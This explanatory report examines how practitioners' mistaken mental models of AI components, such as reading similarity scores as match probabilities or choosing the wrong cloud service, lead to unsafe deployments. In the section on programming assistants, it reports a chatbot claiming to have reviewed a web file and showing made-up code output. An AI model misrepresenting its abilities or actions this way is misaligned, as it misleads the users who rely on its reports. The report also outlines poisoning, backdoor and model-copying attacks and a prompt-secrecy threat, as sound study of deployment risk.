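# How practitioners' mistaken mental models of AI components lead to unsafe deployments

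## AI components, mental models and folk theories

An AI component is a trained model, or a service built on one, that works as part of a larger system. Examples include the face matcher behind a door lock, the image labeller in a photo archive and the language model that drafts replies for a help desk. Many companies that sell such systems are integrators, which means they build a product around a component that someone else trained. They decide what to send the component, what to do with the results and when a person should review them. Practitioner is a broader term for anyone who selects, connects, configures or operates a component at work, from the engineer who sets it up to the guard who watches its alerts.

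Practitioners often cannot see an AI component's training data or inner workings, so they rely on an informal mental model of what it does. A mistake in that mental model can lead to misdeployment, which means using the component for a purpose that its outputs cannot support at an acceptable risk.

### How a team obtains a component

The easiest way to add an AI component is to use a cloud service. Amazon Rekognition, an image-analysis service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), is already trained, and AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* says customers do not need to build or maintain their own deep learning systems. A developer opens an account, sends an image over the internet and gets an answer back.

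A team that wants to keep its images in house can download a model's files instead. In *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition*, Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues (2026) downloaded four models from Hugging Face, a public repository, and ran them locally on a graphics card. The models accept both pictures and text, and each one's files totalled between 16 and 63 gigabytes.

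Integrators of large commercial language models usually send requests to the developer's servers through an application programming interface (API), a set of calls by which one program uses another. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes how product teams then add a system prompt (text placed before the user's input to tell the model how to behave), safety filters, document search and outside tools. These additions can make two products built on the same model behave quite differently.

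To a programmer, an AI component looks like ordinary software. A request to AWS's face-comparison call, *CompareFaces*, contains two images and a few optional settings, and the response is a structure of named fields. The call returns error codes for files that are too large or in the wrong format, but not for wrong answers. Unlike a sorting function, which either works or has a bug that someone can find and fix, a trained component has error rates that depend on its inputs.

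AWS illustrates this in its service card for face matching with two imaginary customers, one that unlocks phones with sharp, well-lit selfies and one that opens a building with a doorway camera, whose pictures are darker and blurrier. Even if both set the service up perfectly, their error rates will likely differ. The card also reports an outside laboratory's test in which the service recognised at least 99.97% of true matches for every demographic group, but the test images had good lighting and no blur, so the figure is a poor guide to the doorway camera's accuracy. AWS warns that outputs may change when the customer's images change or when the service itself does. An integrator's product can therefore start to behave differently even if the team hasn't changed its code.

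### One photograph, three operations

Suppose the doorway camera photographs a man with an umbrella. The building has a stored portrait of a tenant, Mr Novak, and the integrator has three components available.

The matcher takes two images, the doorway photo and the portrait. AWS describes the steps: the service finds the face in each picture, crops and straightens it, converts the crop into a list of numbers, and compares the two lists. Such a list is an embedding. Training arranges the embeddings so that pictures of the same person lie close together and pictures of different people lie further apart. A common measure of closeness treats the two lists, u and v, as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

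cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A vendor may rescale it before showing it to customers. Here the matcher returns a similarity score of 0.93.

The 93% score measures how similar the two pictures are, not the chance that the man is Mr Novak. A brother might score as high, and AWS gives the example of two people who differ only in the shape of their eyes and wear the same sunglasses. To estimate the chance that the man is Mr Novak, the integrator would also need the base rate, which is how common the thing being looked for is among the cases examined. Here, it is the proportion of people claiming to be Mr Novak at the door who really are. Test sets seldom match the base rate among people at a real door. Estrada-Real and colleagues built their test set from 200,000 pairs of faces, exactly half of which showed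 the same person.

The system opens the door only if the score is above a threshold set by the integrator. AWS leaves the choice of threshold to the customer. On its scale of 0 to 100, it gives 95 as an example for verifying identity and 80 for finding faces in photos and films. *CompareFaces* uses 80 unless the developer changes it, so a score of 93 would open the door by default but not at the example threshold for identity checks.

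The classifier takes only the doorway photo as input. Classification assigns an input to one or more categories fixed in advance. The model computes a raw number for each category, and a final step usually converts these numbers to values between 0 and 1. The output is a list of labels with confidence scores, and the top result for this photo is "umbrella, 0.93". The sample output in *DetectLabels*, AWS's documentation for its general image classifier, lists a lighthouse at 98.5, a rock at 79.2 and the sea at 75.1. These scores add up to far more than 100 because the labels are not mutually exclusive; a picture can contain all three things. If the man were carrying an object missing from the list, the classifier could return only the nearest listed categories.

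The 0.93 here applies only to the umbrella, not to who is holding it. It is a probability only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 93 of every 100 labels with that score are right. AWS tells customers in its FAQs, without qualification, that a confidence score "indicates the probability that a given prediction is correct", but this is true for a particular customer only to the extent that the classifier is calibrated on that customer's photographs. AWS lists the classifier's default threshold as 50 in the same FAQs and as 55 on the reference page for the call, so a team that relies on the default should check its actual value.

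The third component is a generative model. It performs generative interpretation, which means it reads an input and produces a description, summary or judgment of it. The integrator sends the model the doorway photo, the portrait with Mr Novak's name, and a written question about who is at the door. Lin explains that a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), a decoding rule picks a token, and the cycle repeats with that token added to the text. After dozens of rounds, the output is a sentence to the effect that this is Mr Novak and that the model is "93% sure".

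The model generated the digits in the same way as the rest of the sentence. It did assign a probability to the token "93", but that was the probability that the text would continue that way, not a direct measure of anything about the man. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out that such a model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from how often they are right. A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), reports that confidence stated in words or percentages tends to be too high.

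A language model's stated confidence carries some information about whether its answer is right. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that language models form an internal assessment of an answer while producing it, before anyone asks for a rating, and that the stated figure draws on this assessment. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested two families of models on 100 trivia questions. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 95% of the time. But rewording the request for a confidence figure, with the answers kept fixed, moved the figure by 0.04 to 0.08 on average and flipped between 4% and 9% of the decisions at a threshold of 0.8. The study is small and did not test face matching. Still, a face matcher has no question to reword, and an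 integrator who treats a language model's "93% sure" as an instrument reading will not think to test whether rewording the request changes it.

Once a similarity score is stored in a database, its format doesn't show whether it came from a generative model or a dedicated face matcher. Estrada-Real and colleagues instructed their generative models to return a similarity score between 0 and 1 with a justification, and one returned 0.55 and mentioned cheekbones. The nine models in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) also returned scores from 0 to 1 when asked whether two photos showed the same person. The best combination of generative models that Estrada-Real and colleagues tried was more accurate on their test set than dedicated face matchers. Even so, problems arise when a team applies a threshold or published error rate for one kind of score to the other.

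Developers can confuse scores even within a single response. *CompareFaces* returns a field named "Similarity" and another named "Confidence", but "Confidence" refers only to whether the box drawn on the image contains a face. A developer who reads it instead of "Similarity" could see a score of 99 for a face that belongs to a different person.

### Mental models

Cognitive psychologists studied this kind of confusion long before face-matching software could be rented. In *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), Donald Norman distinguished a system from two models of it. Designers and teachers devise a conceptual model, which is meant to be accurate and complete. Users form a mental model by using the system, and they rely on it to predict what the system will do. Norman found that mental models are usually inaccurate but have to be functional, so people keep adjusting them until they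 get a workable result. He also found that mental models are incomplete, hard to "run" in the head, and lack firm boundaries, so people confuse similar devices with one another.

His evidence came partly from watching experienced users of pocket calculators. Most had used several kinds and mixed up their features. Before each new problem they pressed the CLEAR button, often several times, on every machine, although only the simplest kind needed clearing. Some knew this was unnecessary, but the habit took a fraction of a second and gave them one rule for all calculators. "Act on anything above 0.9" is the same kind of rule. It means an integrator doesn't have to remember which component produced the number, but applying it wrongly can have more serious consequences than an extra button press.

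### Folk theories and the thermostat

A mental model belongs to one person, while an informal explanation shared by a group is usually called a folk theory. Kempton (1986) defines the term in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*. "Folk" means that a social group shares the theory and that its members acquired it from everyday experience or from each other. "Theory" means that it uses abstractions that apply to many similar situations, yield predictions and guide behaviour. Kempton contrasts folk theories with the institutional theories that specialists learn from scientific literature or experiments. Engineers may still hold folk theories. Lin, who applies the term to language models, argues that "folk" describes the mode of explanation and that researchers can hold a folk account alongside a technical one.

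Kempton interviewed householders in Michigan about their home thermostats. Some held what he called the feedback theory, in which the thermostat switches the furnace on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough, and the furnace always burns at the same rate. This is roughly how the device works. Others held the valve theory, in which the dial controls how much heat comes out. One of them, a well-educated man called Bill, compared the dial to a car's gas pedal. Of the twelve people Kempton interviewed in depth, two described the full valve theory and at least three more described part of it. Drawing also on two other small surveys, he estimated that between 25% and 50% of Americans used at least some of it.

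The valve theory is false, but it served the people who held it fairly well. It correctly predicts that a higher setting burns more fuel, though the real reason is that a warmer house loses more heat through its walls. It also correctly predicts that turning the heat down at night saves money, whereas one informant's husband had used the feedback theory to conclude the opposite. Someone coming in from the cold may even be right to set the dial higher than usual for a while, because walls, furniture and clothing warm up more slowly than the air. However, people who held the valve theory adjusted the dial more than they needed to, and wasted fuel if they forgot to turn it back.

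The rule that a lower thermostat setting means a lower bill can fail when a household switches to a heat pump. A heat pump draws heat from outdoors, and many have an electric resistance heater as a backup. According to the US Department of Energy, lowering a heat pump's thermostat in winter can make it run so inefficiently that the savings disappear, unless the house has a thermostat designed for the purpose. *Heat Pump Tips*, from the electricity cooperative HILCO, advises customers not to turn the setting down by hand if doing so brings on the backup heater, which costs more to run. But the dial looks the same as before, and a householder who has seen the rule hold for twenty winters has no reason to doubt it. A practitioner who takes a similarity threshold that worked on office selfies and uses it in a doorway camera is in much the same position.

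Folk theories are also hard to dislodge. Under questioning, Bill worked out a partial feedback theory himself, but seven months later he told Kempton that he had forgotten it and had probably gone back to his old ways. In *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013), Norman judged the valve theory more harshly than Kempton did, treating it as an error that wastes energy. He added that faulty models of an industrial plant or a passenger aircraft can lead to devastating accidents.

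### From a belief to a harm

For AI components, the suspected path to an accident has four steps: a belief, a design choice, a misread output, and a harm. In the doorway case, the integrator believes that a similarity score is the probability of a match. She sets the lock to open at 0.90, which sounds strict, and does not test the setting on pictures from that camera. A stranger who resembles Mr Novak scores 0.93, so the lock opens. The guard sees "93%" beside the tenant's name and assumes the match is correct, and the stranger enters the building.

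Any of these links can fail. A guard who knows Mr Novak by sight would stop the man. An integrator who understands similarity scores might still leave the threshold at 80 because the launch is on Monday, and the harm would then follow without any false belief at the start. In the thermostat study, behaviour was also an uncertain guide to belief. Bill thought that a higher setting would heat the house faster, but he felt that using one was sinful, so he sometimes worked the dial as a feedback theorist would. Kempton also had two years of automatic records from 26 houses in New Jersey, including one where somebody changed the setting almost every waking hour. He suspected a valve theory, but he had not interviewed the family and acknowledged that they might have been quarrelling over the temperature.

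## What studies have found practitioners believe

Researchers who study AI practitioners cannot read beliefs directly from behaviour, just as Kempton could not from his thermostat records. Most have interviewed practitioners or read what they write online. In the three interview studies described here, researchers spoke to 14, 15 and 20 people who build models or products, and found them partly through their own contacts. Such small samples can show that a belief exists among practitioners but not how common it is.

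It also matters whether someone lacks a belief or holds a false one. An integrator who knows she doesn't understand a score of 0.93 can look up what it means, but one who is sure it is the probability of a match has no reason to. Both might choose the same threshold, so a researcher who saw only the threshold could not tell them apart.

### Accuracy as the only measure

In *Grounding Interactive Machine Learning Tool Design in How Non-Experts Actually Build Models*, Yang, Suh and colleagues (2018) studied people without degrees in machine learning, AI, statistics or mathematics who were building machine learning models. Most had trained as software engineers. The researchers asked 14 of them to walk through a project, interviewed 10 consultants whom some non-experts had hired, and collected 98 survey answers from other non-experts.

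Almost all the non-experts treated percentage accuracy as the only measure of success. Several deployed a model once the figure "looked good", unaware of likely problems such as overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples closely but does worse on new ones. A model can be highly accurate and still be useless. If 10 of a factory's 1,000 machines will break down this month, a classifier that labels every machine healthy is 99% accurate but finds none of the ten.

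When accuracy stalled, most of the non-experts' only remedy was to add more data. None reported removing or simplifying a feature (an input variable), and none of those interviewed doubted that their models were valid. The consultants began with a simple model, changed one part at a time so they would know what had broken it, and watched incoming data for weeks after launch. They also trusted the results less than their clients did.

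For some projects, this confidence did no harm. One developer trained a model to recognise household noises, such as the ding of a microwave. It worked well only in his own home, but he didn't need it anywhere else.

The study shows more reliably what these people did than what they believed. Nobody mentioned overfitting, which could mean that they had never heard of it or that it didn't come up. Some of the bluntest descriptions of non-experts' thinking came from the consultants, who mostly meet people who need help.

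### What developers ask about vision services

The questions practitioners post when they get stuck on a rented component are a different kind of evidence. In *Interpreting Cloud Computer Vision Pain-Points*, Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues (2020) collected 1,425 questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, about image-analysis services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM. The researchers and their assistants sorted the questions by hand into categories from earlier studies of programmers' questions.

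About 32% of the questions were mainly about error messages, and 22% asked how to do something with the service. Another 16% described unexpected results, 15% asked for advice on good practice, and 11% concerned the underlying concepts. Some developers did not know what the "score" in a response meant. One had found that a service could identify faces and asked whether it could also find similar faces in other images, which requires matching rather than detection. Others expected text recognition to read a page with several columns in the right order, or expected every vision service to write captions because one of them did.

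Cummaudo and colleagues concluded that developers had a shallow understanding of the technology. The developers' individual questions support this better than the percentages of posts in each category do. When several raters classified the same 50 posts, their agreement was only 0.148 for one set of categories and 0.295 for the other, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A different team of raters might well have reported different percentages.

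The questions are also mostly evidence of uncertainty rather than mistaken belief. One developer wanted to trigger an action whenever the service detected a banana with a score above a certain level, and asked how to choose and validate a threshold for each item, as a careful integrator should. A developer who confidently mistook the score for a probability would have no reason to post, so a study of questions will tend to miss the people whose beliefs are most likely to cause trouble.

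### Security beliefs borrowed from ordinary software

Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, found something closer to false belief. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how a model learns or responds. For example, an attacker might slip harmful examples into the training data (poisoning) or use a model's outputs to work out whether a particular record was in that data (membership inference). The researchers interviewed 15 practitioners at small European companies and asked them to draw their system and mark where an attack could happen.

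Many participants started to describe an attack on a machine learning model and ended up describing an ordinary break-in. One said that membership inference would be possible only if somebody logged in to the company's computer, although the attacker needs only the model's outputs. Another thought that someone poisoning the training data would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure, but an ordinary user could upload the harmful data. A third took "backdoor" to mean a malicious Python module, but in machine learning it means an input pattern that reliably triggers an output the attacker has chosen.

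A team with this mental model will protect its passwords and servers, but neither precaution stops an attack that comes through the service's normal inputs. Participants' defences also leaned towards conventional security. All thirteen who mentioned a defence named a conventional one, such as encryption or passwords. Eight mentioned something that makes attacks on the model itself harder, but often they had adopted it for another reason. For example, several had people checking the data but did not regard this as a security measure.

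Of the 14 participants who filled in a questionnaire, 12 had taken lectures or seminars in machine learning and nine had a PhD. Participants' claimed familiarity with the attacks was a poor guide to how well they understood them. One who claimed good knowledge thought of poisoning as a problem for neural networks in particular, while another who claimed none correctly explained how an outsider could copy a model by sending it 100,000 images and collecting the results.

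Part of the confusion may come from the word "backdoor", which was the researchers' own and has an older meaning in computer security. Seven participants doubted that real attackers had the motive or the ability to attack their models. Bieringer and colleagues accept that harmful attacks of this kind may still have been rare, although one participant had seen criminals exploit gaps in AI systems to commit semi-automated fraud.

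### Developers who distrust their own guesses

A language model accepts any text and can return almost anything, so its users have even less basis for predicting what it will do. *Prompts Are Programs Too!* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 developers who had built prompts into software. Half had written ten or more such prompts, and 17 opened their latest one during the interview, so they relied less on memory.

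All 20 developers had learned what to expect by running prompts and looking at the results. Eleven said they were not always confident in their understanding. One had never felt able to predict a model's behaviour and did not expect to, and another called the work "a science of faith". These developers knew their understanding was limited, but they still had to write prompts, so they relied on guesses.

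The developers' guesses sometimes contradicted each other. Nine put examples of good answers into their prompts, while three believed that models imitate examples too closely. Five asked the model to explain its answers and felt that this helped them understand the model, although research has found that such explanations may not reflect how the model reached the answer. Six doubted that published advice had improved their prompts. One developer who wanted shorter explanations of computer code for sixth graders got them after adding to the prompt that sixth graders don't really like reading.

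Another developer wanted the model to keep its prompt secret and added what they called "a very light threat" that revealing the information would get them both into trouble and damage careers. The interviews don't show whether the threat worked.

### Expecting abilities the product doesn't have

People's requests to a chatbot suggest what they think it can do. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2026), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, used logs from a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024. The chatbot could only read and write text, and could not open web pages, run code, produce images or recall earlier sessions. The researchers used language models to search 11,429 conversations involving the programming language Python for ones in which the user seemed to assume an ability the chatbot lacked. They then checked 754 conversations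 by hand and found that the user had made such an assumption in 450 of them.

| What the user assumed the chatbot could do | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Read web pages or other online material | 221 |
| Calculate like a calculator or algebra program | 85 |
| Run code | 84 |
| Produce images, plots, audio or video | 62 |
| Recall an earlier session | 8 |
| Use the user's own computer | 7 |
| Know about the latest software versions | 6 |
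| Clear the session on command | 5 |

The chatbot often responded as if it had abilities it lacked. When a user asked about a program on GitHub, a site where developers share code, it said it had reviewed the file and then described the audio format the program produced. Another user gave it eleven numbers and asked which of them added up to 389. It wrote a short program and displayed "output" that included 6 and 14, which were not in the user's list. The chatbot explicitly said it lacked an ability in only about 25% of the conversations about web access and 36% of those about running code.

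O'Brien and colleagues used internet addresses as a rough stand-in for individual users to see whether people repeated the same mistake in later conversations. Users at 144 addresses assumed the chatbot had web access. At 26 of those addresses this happened more than once, and those 26 accounted for nearly half of all such conversations. Nobody repeated the mistake at any of the 62 addresses behind the requests for images and other media. Some mistakes may have persisted because they were harder to notice, since a made-up summary of a web page looks much like a real one, whereas a missing picture is obvious. However, people who didn't get their picture may have stopped using the chatbot.

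Even this rough evidence about repetition is unusual, because researchers in the interview studies spoke to each practitioner only once. When Kempton followed up with Bill, he found that Bill had gone back to his old theory within seven months, a change that a single interview would have missed.

The users were anonymous, and some were probably students rather than practitioners. The researchers marked about 18% of the 450 conversations as possible coursework. A request is also weaker evidence of what someone believes than a direct statement, since people may ask for something just to see what happens. In an earlier round, the researchers tried to count users who expected the chatbot to test whether a program worked, but dropped the category because they could not agree on what users meant by "works".

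### Six folk theories about language models

Nearly all the mistakes in the chatbot logs are overestimates of the product. Lin describes six common misconceptions about language models. Several underestimate the models, and all six contain some truth. In the table, weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and fine-tuning is further training that adjusts them.

| Folk theory | What is right about it | What it leaves out |
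|---|---|---|
| It is just autocomplete | The first stage of training teaches the model to predict the next token | Later training and outside tools change what the whole product can do |
| It gives the average of the internet | The model learns which continuations are likely | Any one answer also depends on the prompt and settings |
| It just memorises its training data | Models do reproduce some passages | Most output combines patterns from many sources |
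| It remembers everything I say, or nothing | The weights don't change during use | The product may store chats and add them to later prompts |
| Safety training is a removable filter | Some products do have separate filters | Fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's skills |
| It thinks like a person, or understands nothing | Models do many tasks well without a human-like mind | Skill at a task is separate from having beliefs or intentions |

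The fourth misconception matters particularly to integrators. Suppose a help-desk team corrects its chatbot's answer about refunds and expects it to remember the correction the next day. Unless the product saves the correction and adds it to later prompts, the chatbot may give the next customer the same wrong answer. A team that instead believes nothing is saved could overlook a log full of customers' personal details.

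Lin's conceptual analysis uses the AI policies of scientific publishers as illustrations and does not measure how many practitioners hold each belief. It cites experiments that show how much the description "just autocomplete" can mislead. GeneGPT, a system that connected a language model to public genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, although the model still worked by predicting tokens. Models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

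The way people work with a model can also hide how capable it is. In a 2024 trial that Lin describes, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that could have been due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. A later trial used the same cases but had the doctor and the model assess each one independently before the model wrote a synthesis. Accuracy was 82% to 85%, compared with 75% for doctors using conventional resources. A hospital that had seen only the doctors' scores in the first trial could have concluded that the model was of little use.

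Underestimating a component can be unsafe as well as wasteful. When a product treats a model's output as a command to search a database or send a message, the model's next-token predictions determine what the product does. A team that thinks of the model as autocomplete may not consider what it could do with the access they have given it.

### Beliefs that go out of date

A belief about a component can also become false when the component changes. In 2023, OpenAI gave GPT-4 the ability to run Python code, at first only for subscribers who switched it on. A request to "run this code" could therefore be sensible in one product but a mistake in another built on the same model.

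*What Survives the Next Model?* (Mozumder, 2026) tested how quickly newer models overtake expert work. It examined research papers that presented elaborate software built around a language model to improve its performance on programming tasks. For between 37% and 63% of the papers, a newer model with a single automatically written prompt did better than the paper's tool from a year earlier. Tools for writing or repairing code were the easiest to replace, while tools that gave the model additional insights held up better.

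Prompting advice also goes out of date, faster for some models than for others. In *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) partly repeated a study from the previous year. Newer GPT models gained less from structured prompts than older ones had, and sometimes did worse with them. Qwen models still benefited substantially from examples in the prompt. The developers who disagreed about prompt examples when Liang and colleagues interviewed them could therefore each have been right about the model they were using.

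An outdated belief can also leave a safeguard missing. For example, a team may have given an assistant broad permissions two years ago because they thought it wasn't capable enough to misuse them, then switched to a newer model without changing the permissions.

### Tips, threats and other prompt lore

Some prompting advice assumes that a model, like an employee, will try harder for money or praise. Researchers can test this assumption more easily than most folk theories by adding a sentence to a prompt and comparing the results.

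Offering models money appears not to improve their performance. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort. Each model attempted each task 20 times with a neutral prompt. In other versions, the prompt offered payment for every correct answer, told the model to behave like a human participant, or did both. None of these changes made a significant difference. Some tasks left no room for improvement, such as adding three numbers, which the models always did correctly. But with the neutral prompt, they averaged only 25% on Sudoku puzzles and 27% on counting the zeros in a grid.

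Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models write better when promised a reward they seem to favour. They asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and ranked the outcomes by each model's choices. They then gave the models four kinds of writing task and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won a competition. A panel of other language models compared the pieces without seeing the promised reward. Pieces written for a favoured outcome won 51% of the decided comparisons, about what chance would produce.

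Asking for more effort did work in the same experiment. When the prompt stressed the importance of the competition and the need to perform well, the resulting piece won 77% of the time, with a statistically clear improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" raised the win rate to 61%, with a clear effect in 10 of the 28. So this belief has some support, at least for writing. But the appeals for effort also made the texts longer, and the judges tended to prefer longer texts. An integrator who needs correct facts can't assume that the same appeals will help.

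The evidence on tone is mixed. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) reports that rude prompts rarely improved accuracy in GPT, Gemini and Llama models and usually made it slightly worse. *Mind Your Tone* (2025) reports the opposite for multiple-choice questions. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) found that adding emotional language to a prompt changed accuracy by less than 2%. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that politeness helped with some questions and hurt with others, and that it was hard to predict which. A developer who tests a polite prompt on only a few questions could easily draw a conclusion that doesn't hold for others.

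These experiments don't show whether the "very light threat" worked, because they mainly measured correct answers or good writing, whereas the developer wanted to keep a prompt secret. A direct test would be to try to extract the prompt many times, with and without the threat, and to repeat this whenever the model changed.

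## Choosing the wrong kind of component

Practitioners' beliefs about AI components first affect a product when they choose which component to use. Cloud services often offer several components that accept the same input and return similar output but are designed for different tasks. A developer who picks the wrong one still gets a valid response instead of an error, so the product can appear to work.

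In *Are Machine Learning Cloud APIs Used Correctly?*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2021) looked for such mistakes in 360 open-source applications that used Google or Amazon services for images, language or speech, and found at least one misuse in 69% of them. Most of the applications were only a year or two old, and their public bug records rarely mentioned misuse of the services, so the researchers read the manuals, measured how the services behaved and checked every call by hand. Whenever they suspected a misuse, they ran the application and compared the result with another way of using the service.

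Many of these misuses did not involve choosing the wrong component. For example, 206 applications sent files to a service without checking that it could accept them. In far fewer applications, developers had confused one component with another. In a larger number, they had misread the output of a sentiment service, which estimates whether a text is positive or negative.

| Confusion | Applications affected | Share of applications using these services |
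|---|---|---|
| Labelling a whole image or finding the objects in it | 5 of 57 | 9% |
| Reading short pieces of text or whole documents | 6 of 52 | 11% |
| Judging the sentiment of a whole text or towards each thing it mentions | 4 of 86 | 5% |
| Using only part of the sentiment service's output | 24 of 62 | 39% |

### Whole images and single objects

Whats-In-Your-Fridge, one of the 360 applications, takes a photo of the inside of a fridge, sends it to a cloud service to identify the food, and suggests recipes. This requires object detection, which finds and labels each item in a picture, but the developers used image classification, which labels the picture as a whole. The application therefore misses most of the food, and Wan and colleagues judged it unusable.

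A developer could easily make this mistake, since both services take a photo and return words with scores. Both may return "milk" for a close-up of a milk carton because the carton fills the picture, and the difference appears only when the photo contains twenty things.

Phoenix, a program meant to detect fire in photos and warn people, has the same fault. If a wastepaper basket in a living room has just caught fire, labels for the whole photo may describe the room and its furniture rather than the fire, and the program would give no warning while the fire was still small enough to put out. The developers confirmed the bug when the researchers reported it.

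*Keeper* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), by several of the same researchers, describes a second fault in Phoenix. The program takes the classifier's top three labels and sounds the alarm if one of them is "fire". For one photo of a forest fire, the labels were "Ecoregion", "plant" and "flame". The classifier had recognised the flames, but the alarm didn't sound. In tests on pictures of fire, the alarm sounded only 41% of the time. Adding "flame" and "ash" to the labels that trigger the alarm increased this to 85%, with no false alarms in the test.

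Phoenix still uses the wrong component after this repair. The test pictures came from an image search for "fire", which probably returns mostly large, obvious flames, so the repaired program may do worse than 85% on small fires, such as a burning wastepaper basket.

In another application, which checks people's clothes, changing the component helped much more than changing the label the program looked for. The original label was "person", which the image classifier never returns. Replacing it with "human" made the program work on only 45% of the test pictures, because the classifier tends to describe pictures of people by their clothes and hairstyles. Switching to object detection made the program work on 100% of them.

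### Text and sentiment

Google offers one service for reading short text in an image, such as a street sign, and another for reading documents. Wan and colleagues measured an error rate of about 18% for the short-text service on handwritten paragraphs, while the document service made almost no mistakes. The short-text service also failed to assemble complete paragraphs from multi-column pages. An application called PDF-to-text used the short-text service for scanned documents. The manuals did not clearly explain how much the two services differed in accuracy, so a developer could have read them and still made the wrong choice.

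One of the sentiment services estimates the overall emotion of a text, and the other estimates the emotion towards each person or thing the text mentions. If a guest writes an otherwise glowing review that complains bitterly about the breakfast, a hotel that uses the overall score to judge its breakfast would wrongly conclude that the guest liked it.

A developer can also choose the right service and misinterpret its output. Google's overall sentiment service returns a score from −1 to 1, which indicates whether the text is negative or positive, and a magnitude from 0 upwards, which indicates how strong the emotion is. According to the researchers' reading of Google's manual, a text is neutral if either number is close to zero, for example below 0.15 in absolute value. JournalBot, a diary application, used only the score. It would therefore treat a neutral entry scoring −0.05 as negative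 and show the writer the message "you might not be going through the best of time".

### Danger, delay and cost

Wan and colleagues classed only four misuses, the confusions in the table, as lowering accuracy. These affected at most 39 of the 360 applications, or about 11%, and fewer if some had more than one. The 69% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many products could endanger someone.

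Many of the other misuses only waste time or money. Jiang-Jung-Dian, which writes meeting reports, took more than eight minutes to process a one-minute recording. Most of that time was spent on a single call to a service designed for very large jobs, and a faster version of the service cut that step from 410 seconds to about one. Another application split recordings into clips of one or two seconds, but Google charged for at least 15 seconds per clip, so processing a minute of audio cost about 50 cents instead of 3. A card game repeatedly used a paid cloud service to generate the same spoken phrases, such as "You won".

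Whether a misuse is dangerous depends on what the product does. A delay is harmless in a meeting report but not in a live monitor. Potty-Pot, which listens for offensive language, records five seconds of speech and waits about five seconds for the result before recording again. If people keep talking, it misses about half of what they say. Automatic-Door, which uses Amazon's face comparison to decide whether to open a door, doesn't check that its pictures are below the service's limit of 5 megabytes. With a high-resolution camera it could stop working, which might leave the door locked or open depending on its design.

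The study found faults in the applications' code but did not report any injuries. Wan and colleagues could not tell how seriously people used the applications, and they describe Phoenix as a simple demonstration program. Phoenix is evidence that developers make this mistake when building a fire alarm, but not that anyone relied on the alarm.

### Why ordinary tests miss these errors

Programmers usually test software by giving it inputs with known correct outputs, but this works badly for Phoenix. Few randomly chosen photos contain fire, so most never reach the code that sounds the alarm. Someone also has to look at each photo to decide whether the alarm should have sounded. If a photo of a fire produces no alarm, the developer can easily blame the classifier, since people expect trained models to make mistakes.

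Programmers often judge a set of tests by its branch coverage, the share of a program's possible paths that the tests run. Wan and colleagues found that, for 49 applications that used image services, 100 randomly chosen real photos covered about 75% of the paths and randomly generated data covered about 49%. Even full coverage would not have exposed the fault in Phoenix, because one photo of a bonfire is enough to run the alarm code but wouldn't show how many other fires the program would miss.

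Most of these failures produce no error message. *Run-Time Prevention of Software Integration Failures of Machine Learning APIs* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of 100 tests on each of 55 applications. Of the 5,500 tests, 860 failed. Four of those failures were crashes, and in the other 856 the program kept running but did the wrong thing. The researchers chose test inputs to exercise every path, so the failure rate in everyday use could be higher or lower.

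In 566 of the 860 failures, the service gave a correct answer that the program wasn't written to handle. One of the 55 applications, Flood-Depths, estimates the depth of floodwater from the vehicles in street pictures. It looks for the labels "Car", "Van", "Truck", "Boat" and "Toy vehicle". In one video, the service labelled a car "vehicle", so the program ignored it, which was the developer's mistake. The model also made a mistake, recognising a van in one frame but missing it in the next, almost identical one. Both errors can make the program underestimate the flood, and a developer who sees only the final estimate can't tell them apart.

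### Newer evidence

The 2021 study examined code from August 2020, which is old for this field. In *A Comprehensive Multi-Vocal Empirical Study of ML Cloud Service Misuses*, Ben Amor, Abdellatif and Ghaleb (2025) looked at newer projects and also asked practitioners about their experience. They sampled 377 projects from GitHub, but many were demonstrations or only mentioned cloud services. In the remaining 87, they found 290 misuses of 20 types. Most types concerned how developers train, deploy or monitor their own models, which the earlier study did not cover.

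Fifty practitioners, about a third of them machine learning engineers, completed the survey. Of these, 14% said they had encountered calls to the wrong service in most of their projects, 60% in some and 26% never. Twenty percent said they had encountered misread output in most projects, and 62% in some.

These figures look much higher than the 5% to 11% in the 2021 study, but they are percentages of people, not of applications. An engineer who has seen one wrong choice in ten projects belongs to the 60%. The survey suggests that the mistake is familiar in industry but does not show how often it happens. It may also miss cases that nobody noticed, since respondents with more AI experience tended to recognise more of the 20 practices as misuses.

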